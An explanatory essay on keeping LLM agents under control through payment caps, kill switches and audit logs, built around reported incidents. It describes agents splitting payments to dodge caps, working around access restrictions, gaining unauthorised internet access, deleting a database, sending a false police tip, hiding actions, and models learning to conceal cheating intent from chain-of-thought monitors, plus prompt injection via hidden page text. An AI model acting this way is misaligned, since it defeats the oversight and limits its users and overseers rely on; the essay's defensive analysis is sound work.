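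An agent might also get around the cap by buying a $380 printer with two payments of $190. ESMA expects trading firms to stop traders from splitting large orders to get around limits, and a card issuer could add up payments to the same seller to stop agents from doing the same.

Caps also block purchases that the office wants. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 purchases a year and the $200 cap blocks 32 of them. Thirty are legitimate, and two are mistakes that would have cost $900 each. The cap saves $1,800, so it is worth having if blocking a legitimate purchase costs less than $60 on average ($1,800 / 30). It probably costs less than that if the block takes up ten minutes of an employee's time, but it costs more if a fare rises by $150 while the purchase is on hold.

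The office can make false refusals less disruptive by using a soft block at $200, which sends the purchase to an employee for approval, and a hard block at $2,000. Thirty-two requests a year are few enough for someone to read properly, unlike the 711 warnings at Citigroup. The hard block can be set quite high, like Citigroup's limit on baskets in New York.

### The tip that emptied a wallet

On 22 February 2026 an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent a large amount of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke. The price of such a coin can change quickly, and estimates of the transfer's value differ. The agent's own post, quoted by ForkLog, gives about $250,000. Its builder, an OpenAI employee called Nik Pash, puts the amount at about $450,000, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to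 Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the recipient could sell only about $40,000 worth.

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes an agent that he had given a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a memecoin in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged it for money online.

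Then the agent's session crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed tipping, but did not recover the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. Someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the whole 52 million for the tokens it had just bought and sent them all.

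Finance Magnates describes a simpler error, in which the agent sent a thousand times the intended 52,439 tokens. Pash's explanation is probably more reliable because he had access to the system. In either case, a cap of $500 per transfer would probably have stopped the payment.

A dollar cap requires a price, though, and these tokens had several. If the wallet can't find a reliable price, it should refuse the transfer. It could also use a limit that doesn't depend on price, such as 1% of its tokens per transfer. That limit would have cut the loss to about $4,500 at Pash's valuation.

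The case also shows a weakness of dedicated accounts. Robinhood's customers can limit an agent to the money they deposit, but Pash deposited $50,000 and the agent gave away several times that, because strangers had added to the wallet. The publicity then brought in enough trading fees to leave over $300,000 in the wallet by the end of the day, but few users could count on such a recovery.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

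If Pash had told the agent never to send more than $500, it would probably have made no difference, because the agent put the amount at about $300, within that limit. The agent's instructions already included "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026).

A model reads its instructions as text, along with everything else in its input. Hidden text on a web page can override them, and a model sometimes breaks a rule that it can still repeat. After deleting the database, the coding agent listed the safety rules it had violated.

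A spending limit enforced by the payment system applies to the actual payment, even if the model misunderstands that payment. The card issuer or wallet should track the total spent, and the agent's login should not let it raise the limit or add another card. Similarly, an agent that must never delete backups should not have credentials that allow it to.

Some financial companies already offer such controls. According to Finder's review of brokers' disclosures, Coinbase gives an agent an isolated account in which the customer can cap the total capital and the size of each trade, and choose which assets the agent may trade. Finder lists no cap on trade size for Robinhood, Public or SoFi. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade. At Public, the customer approves each agent before it starts. SoFi lets customers test trading rules on past prices, which can show whether a rule would have made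 money but not whether an agent will misread it.

### Blocking, cancelling and reversing

Stopping an agent can mean blocking its future actions, cancelling its pending ones or reversing those it has finished. These are separate tasks, and different companies often handle them.

Suppose a company's agent prepares an invitation for 500 clients with the wrong date, and an employee notices after 180 have gone out. She can withdraw the agent's access at once, which stops it from writing more emails or booking a caterer. But the other 320 invitations are already in the mail service's queue and will go out whether or not the agent is running, so she has to cancel them there. She can't unsend the first 180, so the best she can do for those clients is send a correction.

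A trading firm can cancel pending orders fairly easily because each exchange keeps a record of open orders. An LLM agent's pending actions may be spread across a mail service, several shops and other agents, so the company running it needs its own list of everything the agent has started. The agent shouldn't hold the only copy, because it could lose the list in a crash, as the agent Lobstar Wilde lost track of its tokens.

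How an agent carries out an action mostly determines whether anyone can reverse it. A shop may accept a return, and a card issuer may reverse a charge if there are valid grounds for a chargeback. The OECD's entry describes blockchain transfers as irreversible, and Finance Magnates found no sign that anyone had reversed this transfer. Agents should therefore have lower spending limits for irreversible payments.

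### Who has to notice

A kill switch does nothing until someone notices the fault, as was the case at Citigroup. Pash found out when people online began tagging him, and by then the tokens were gone. No human could have intervened in the nine seconds it took to delete the database.

Fast failures need an automatic stop. The payment system could suspend an agent after three refused payments in an hour and keep it suspended until a person has reviewed it, much like the throttle that European rules require for trading algorithms. This would catch an agent that keeps retrying a blocked purchase, but it would not have protected the database, because a single permitted command did all the damage.

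To catch slower faults, someone has to review what the agent has done. Another AI system could do some of this review, but it may not be a good substitute for a person. The improved version of Anthropic's vending machine had a second AI agent acting as its "CEO", and it still lost money at the *Wall Street Journal*.

A business that deploys an agent can assign an employee to monitor it. A consumer can't reasonably watch her agent all night, and she sees only her own purchases. The agent's provider can see refused payments across all its users, so it should be able to notice within hours that an update has made the agent worse. That is a good reason to make the provider responsible for monitoring, even if the consumer sets her own spending caps.

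### When stopping midway does harm

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* compares the control to the red emergency-stop button on a factory floor. The comparison slightly understates the risk, because engineers can design a factory machine to stop safely, whereas an LLM agent chooses its own steps and is unsafe to stop between some of them.

For example, an agent might change a passenger's flight by cancelling her old ticket and then buying a new one. If someone stops it between the two steps, she has no flight. Buying the new ticket first would make the agent much safer to stop, although she would briefly be paying for both.

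A spending cap can also stop an agent partway through a task. Suppose an agent with a $500 daily cap buys an outbound train ticket for $180 and a hotel room for $190, and then tries to buy a return ticket for $180. The total would be $550, so the issuer refuses the last purchase and leaves the user without a return ticket. It would be better to check the cost of the whole trip before the agent buys anything.

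Database software handles unfinished work by grouping changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. An agent booking a train and a hotel has no equivalent, because neither company will undo its sale when the other's fails. In that case, it is usually safest for the agent to pause and list the unfinished steps for a person to complete, provided someone reads the list soon.

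### What agent products offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), the most detailed survey, covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could run autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee might hesitate to do that over one bad email, since it would also halt agents that were working properly.

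Fewer agents asked for approval before risky steps than might be expected. Four of the 30 agents, all browser agents, asked the user to approve only high-risk steps such as payments and logins. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet did not ask for approval after the user had started it. HubSpot's agents required approval by default, but a business could let them run in the background without it.

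Monitoring was also weak. Twelve of the 30 either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a usage limit. Without better monitoring, users may not know when to stop an agent, which makes a stop button much less useful.

According to its *Further Details* page, the AI Agent Index based these findings on public information and did no experimental testing, so an agent could have an undocumented stop button, or a documented one that works badly. The products have also changed since. MuleSoft, a business software company, now sells a kill switch that can stop a single request, a conversation, one agent or all of a customer's agents. The switch is in the gateway that carries the agent's traffic, which is the right place for it. However, this description comes from MuleSoft's marketing, and a gateway can stop only what passes through it.

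### Microsoft's draft code

A control outside the model works better if the model doesn't try to get around it. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. The code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and plans to use the code in training. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

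Treating any breach as a failure is probably the more useful rule for everyday work. An agent trained mainly to finish tasks has an incentive to split the payment for the $380 printer in two. Anthropic reported in October that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Under Microsoft's rule, buying the printer that way would count as failing the task.

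But a code used in training, like an instruction, affects only how a model tends to behave, and developers can't guarantee the result. Training may be harder than an instruction for a malicious web page to override, but it can't replace a cap in the payment system. Good training is still needed alongside the cap, because a very capable agent may find a path that nobody thought to block, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reports that those agents at times tried to hide what they had done.

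A claimant might cite the code as evidence of the precautions Microsoft considered necessary, though it is not a promise to compensate anyone.

### Limits that rise with a good record

The main objection to tight limits is that they remove the reason to have an agent. A $200 cap rules out most flights and laptops, and an agent that has to ask about each of them saves its user little time. For weeks, Pash gave his agent no money and let it talk to nobody but him, but in his words, "harmless is boring and I got bored". He then gave it $50,000, a social media account and access to trading systems in the same week.

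An office could raise the cap as the agent builds up a record, using the rule of three to decide how quickly. If the agent makes 300 purchases without an error, its true error rate is probably below 1%. With a $200 cap, the expected loss is then at most about $2 a purchase. After 1,500 purchases without an error, the rate is probably below 0.2%, and the office could raise the cap to $1,000 while keeping the same $2 limit on expected loss. This gradual increase would have suited Pash better than a jump from nothing to $50,000.

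However, the record has to be for similar work. Buying paper 1,500 times is little evidence that an agent can book flights. Utah similarly requires Doctronic to build a separate record for each group of drugs. The count should arguably also restart when the developer changes the model, because the new version may make different mistakes. Even a long record is weak evidence about rare disasters, so the office should keep a hard block well above the ordinary cap.

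At 20 purchases a day, the office's agent would reach 1,500 in 75 working days. A household whose agent buys three things a week would need almost ten years. Individual users therefore can't build a useful record, but a provider could combine the results of thousands of users running the same version. Someone other than the provider should check how it counts errors, because higher limits make its product more useful and so benefit the provider.

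## Audit trails for LLM agents

An audit trail is a record, made as events happen, that lets an outsider reconstruct who or what did what, and when. A run of 1,500 purchases without an error means little without a reliable log of what the user asked for and what the agent bought. Trading firms, device makers and banks already have to keep such records, but an injured person can't always use them.

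### Who keeps the record and who may see it

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to explain this "flash crash", partly because records of the orders were scattered across many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report to it every order for US-listed shares and options, along with any later changes, cancellations and trades, normally by the next morning. Common identifiers let a regulator follow an order from one firm to the next.

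If an agent bought $100 of a falling stock 30 times in a day, the SEC could trace all 30 orders this way. But the trail begins when the broker receives an order, so it wouldn't include the customer's instructions to the agent.

| Record | Who keeps it | Who may see it | Who loses if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The exchanges and FINRA, using reports from brokers | Regulators | The firm that failed to report, through a fine |
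| Event log of an insulin controller | The device and often its manufacturer | The manufacturer, regulators, and the patient's lawyers if a court orders it | In the US, usually the patient, who has to prove her case |
| A bank's evidence of a payment | The bank | The customer can ask for copies of what the bank relied on | The bank, which has to prove that she authorised the payment |

Only the bank's customer automatically benefits when a record is missing. An American court can penalise a manufacturer that destroys a log while expecting a lawsuit, but this doesn't help the patient much if the pump never stored the reading. The EU Product Liability Directive helps patients more, because it creates a presumption against a manufacturer that withholds evidence.

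### What an agent's record would need

Suppose an office's agent buys $180 of toner that doesn't fit the printer. The office manager may have named the wrong printer, the shop may have listed the wrong models, or the agent may have misread a correct page. Each explanation points to a different party, and the card statement is the same in all of them. To tell them apart, an investigator would need:

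- the manager's instruction in her own words, and any conditions the agent derived from it
- the version of the model, its settings, and the deployer's standing instructions
- the pages and messages the agent read, as they were at the time
- each tool call (a request from the agent to other software, such as "place this order") and the reply
- each approval, including who gave it and what the screen showed
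- the identity of every agent involved, and whom it was acting for

The audit trail should include the pages the agent saw, because the shop might correct its listing the next day. It should also include the approval screen, because the manager's approval is weak evidence if the screen showed only a total.

These entries also have to be linked across companies. In the case of the agent that bought a shirt after its user told it only to look for one, Fortune points out that three companies could each hold an accurate record. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge. But nothing in these records links the charge to the instruction. The retailer may recognise the provider without knowing which of its agents placed the order, and the payment service may use a different label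 for the customer.

One remedy is for the provider to sign a record linking the user's account, the particular agent and the task, and for every company to store the task's identifier with its part of the transaction. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would achieve part of this. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for proving delegation. It wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies, which the shirt's buyer lacks.

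An identifier also has to lead to someone who can pay damages. Blycha and colleagues note that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a legal person. This would help most when one agent hires another, though it would cover only agents that someone has registered. For an ordinary purchase, the provider could probably just attach its own legal name and a task number.

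Nobody should be able to rewrite the log afterwards. A common method is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 41, so an investigator can see the change. The company could still hide the change by recalculating the later hashes, so it needs to deposit the latest one regularly with an outsider. This method can't detect an entry that was false from the start. The agent's login should also let it add entries but not delete them, because an agent able to delete a company's backups could also delete its log.

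### Why rerunning the agent may not reproduce the mistake

The programs in Quoine v B2C2 were deterministic, so an expert could have rerun them and got the same result. This is much harder with an LLM agent, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is usually chosen with some randomness. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

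The operator can set the software to always pick the most likely token, but the result may still vary. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same question 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They then rewrote the calculations so that all 1,000 answers matched, but this made the model slower.

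The longer a task is, the less likely a rerun is to match the original. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of coming out the same, the whole run has only a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰). The shop's page may also have changed since the original run, or the developer may have withdrawn the model.

Investigators can learn more by rerunning a single decision. They give the same model the exact input it had just before the purchase and ask for the next step 200 times. If it picks the wrong toner 60 times, the original mistake was not a rare event. They can then remove one sentence from the shop's page and repeat the test. If the errors fall to 4 in 200, that sentence probably caused most of them. This is good evidence of cause, but it depends on a complete record of what the agent read and on the developer keeping the old model available.

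### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An auditor might read it to find out why an agent bought the wrong toner, but Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this text often leaves out what determined the answer. Reed and colleagues base their doubts about such explanations on that paper.

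For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how an older Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

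Later tests were more encouraging for hard tasks. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had trouble hiding what they were doing if they couldn't do the task without writing out the steps. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The difference between easy tasks, such as choosing toner, and hard ones seems more likely to last.

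A court should give more weight to what an agent's reasoning mentions than to what it leaves out. If an agent wrote "the page says to send a deposit to this account" and then sent the money, that is strong evidence of prompt injection. But the page may have caused the payment even if the agent didn't mention it.

Using an LLM agent's written reasoning as evidence in court could make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI's researchers penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat, and it learned to keep cheating without showing that intention (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). A developer that loses lawsuits because of what its model's reasoning revealed would have a reason to train the model to reveal less.

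### A false police tip

A good log is of little use unless someone reads the relevant part. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have been online.

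Anthropic used an AI agent for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. Searches like this would be easier if an agent's log also recorded what the agent was connected to, which may differ from what its instructions say.

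Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work, so some automated review is unavoidable. Finding the four known cases again is a reasonable check on the method, but it doesn't show how many others Claude missed.

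In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, including working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. It had been making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody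 investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

A log could contain this action without anyone noticing, because an entry showing that an agent filled in a form and got a confirmation looks like a successful task. To catch it, someone would have had to decide beforehand that forms on police websites should trigger an alert or, better, a hard block. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A deadline for alerts, like the five seconds in European trading rules, would make sense for actions that an agent can't undo.

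### The FTC chairman's remarks

Two weeks before that report, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, objected at a Reuters event in Austin to descriptions of agents as actors that "break loose". *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports him as saying that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems following someone's instructions.

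Ferguson's conference remark that "audit trails tell the real story" is not binding. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* therefore goes too far in saying that it creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. But the FTC confirmed five days later that it was investigating AI laboratories (BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026), and a company without such logs will find it harder to show investigators that its controls worked.

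Ferguson is right that calling an agent autonomous shouldn't excuse the company behind it, though his account of the evidence is too simple. In the Philadelphia case, the log shows an instruction to carry out example tasks, but nobody had asked the agent to invent a witness. Anthropic is responsible for the test either way. If a customer had given the same instruction to an agent bought from a developer, the customer and the developer could both cite the log in their own defence.

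A full log may help a defendant. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that the main US hacking statute applies only to people who intentionally access a computer. A log showing that nobody asked the agent to break in is good evidence against the intent that a prosecutor has to prove.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

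These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as assessing people's credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

Even then, the Act will leave large gaps. Most shopping agents aren't high-risk, and neither is AI-based trading. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. A UK customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and a patient usually has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so the logs could be deleted before either complains.

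### Private messages and trade secrets

Keeping a complete record of an agent's work for longer increases the privacy risk to people who never agreed to be in it. An agent that books a family trip may read years of email, including a friend's messages about her divorce, and a complete record would contain those messages. The Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks US stock and options trades, raised a similar concern on a larger scale. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send it individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

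The provider can store different records in different ways. It could keep the instruction, tool calls and approvals for the full period, and encrypt the private material so that staff can open it only when there is a dispute. For email that stays in the user's own account, the provider could keep only a hash. If the user later produces the message, the hash shows whether it is the one the agent read. But a hash can't restore a message the user has deleted or the earlier version of a shop's page that has since changed.

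Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse access. The office with the useless toner needs to see its instruction, the shop's page, the order and the approval, none of which reveals how the developer built the model. The deployer's standing instructions are more sensitive, but they may matter, for example if the deployer told the agent to prefer certain sellers. In a large case, a court can let an independent expert read them in confidence. That would cost far more than $180, so in small disputes the deployer should have to either disclose the relevant passage or give up any argument that depends on it.

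### Making the record count

A duty to retain records works well when a regulator enforces it. From December 2021, the SEC imposed over $2 billion in penalties on financial firms that had failed to keep their staff's business messages on WhatsApp and similar services. The SEC didn't have to show that a customer had lost money. But no regulator inspects most shopping agents, and a retention duty alone doesn't give users access to the records.

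A right of access would help her more. A court can order disclosure, but going to court isn't worthwhile for a small mistake, such as an agent buying the wrong toner. Under banking rules, a bank that rejects a claim has to supply copies of its evidence on request, so the customer doesn't need a court order. The law could require an agent's provider to do the same whenever it refuses to pay for an alleged mistake.

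That right has little effect if the provider can reply that it kept no record. If the provider can't produce the part of the log it controlled, the court or arbitrator should therefore presume that the agent departed from the instruction, unless the provider proves otherwise. Reed and colleagues identified an incentive to monitor agents less closely, which this presumption also weakens.

Storage costs too little to justify not keeping logs. A task in which the agent reads 100,000 words produces roughly 600 kilobytes of text, which costs well under a cent to store for a year at ordinary cloud prices. Screenshots might raise that to a few cents. Keeping the data secure costs more, and a small deployer may never receive some of the data, such as notice that the developer has changed the model, so the presumption should apply only to whoever controlled the missing records. It also needs a deadline,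 because otherwise a user could wait until the provider had lawfully deleted the log and then invent a complaint. If users had 13 months to complain, providers could safely delete most records after 14.

An audit log doesn't help a third party who doesn't know that an agent was involved. Police who receive a made-up tip from an agent, for example, wouldn't know whose log to request. Websites could require forms submitted by agents to include an identifier that leads to the responsible company. The software that carries the agent's traffic should attach this identifier automatically, since a model that writes as if it were a witness may leave it out.
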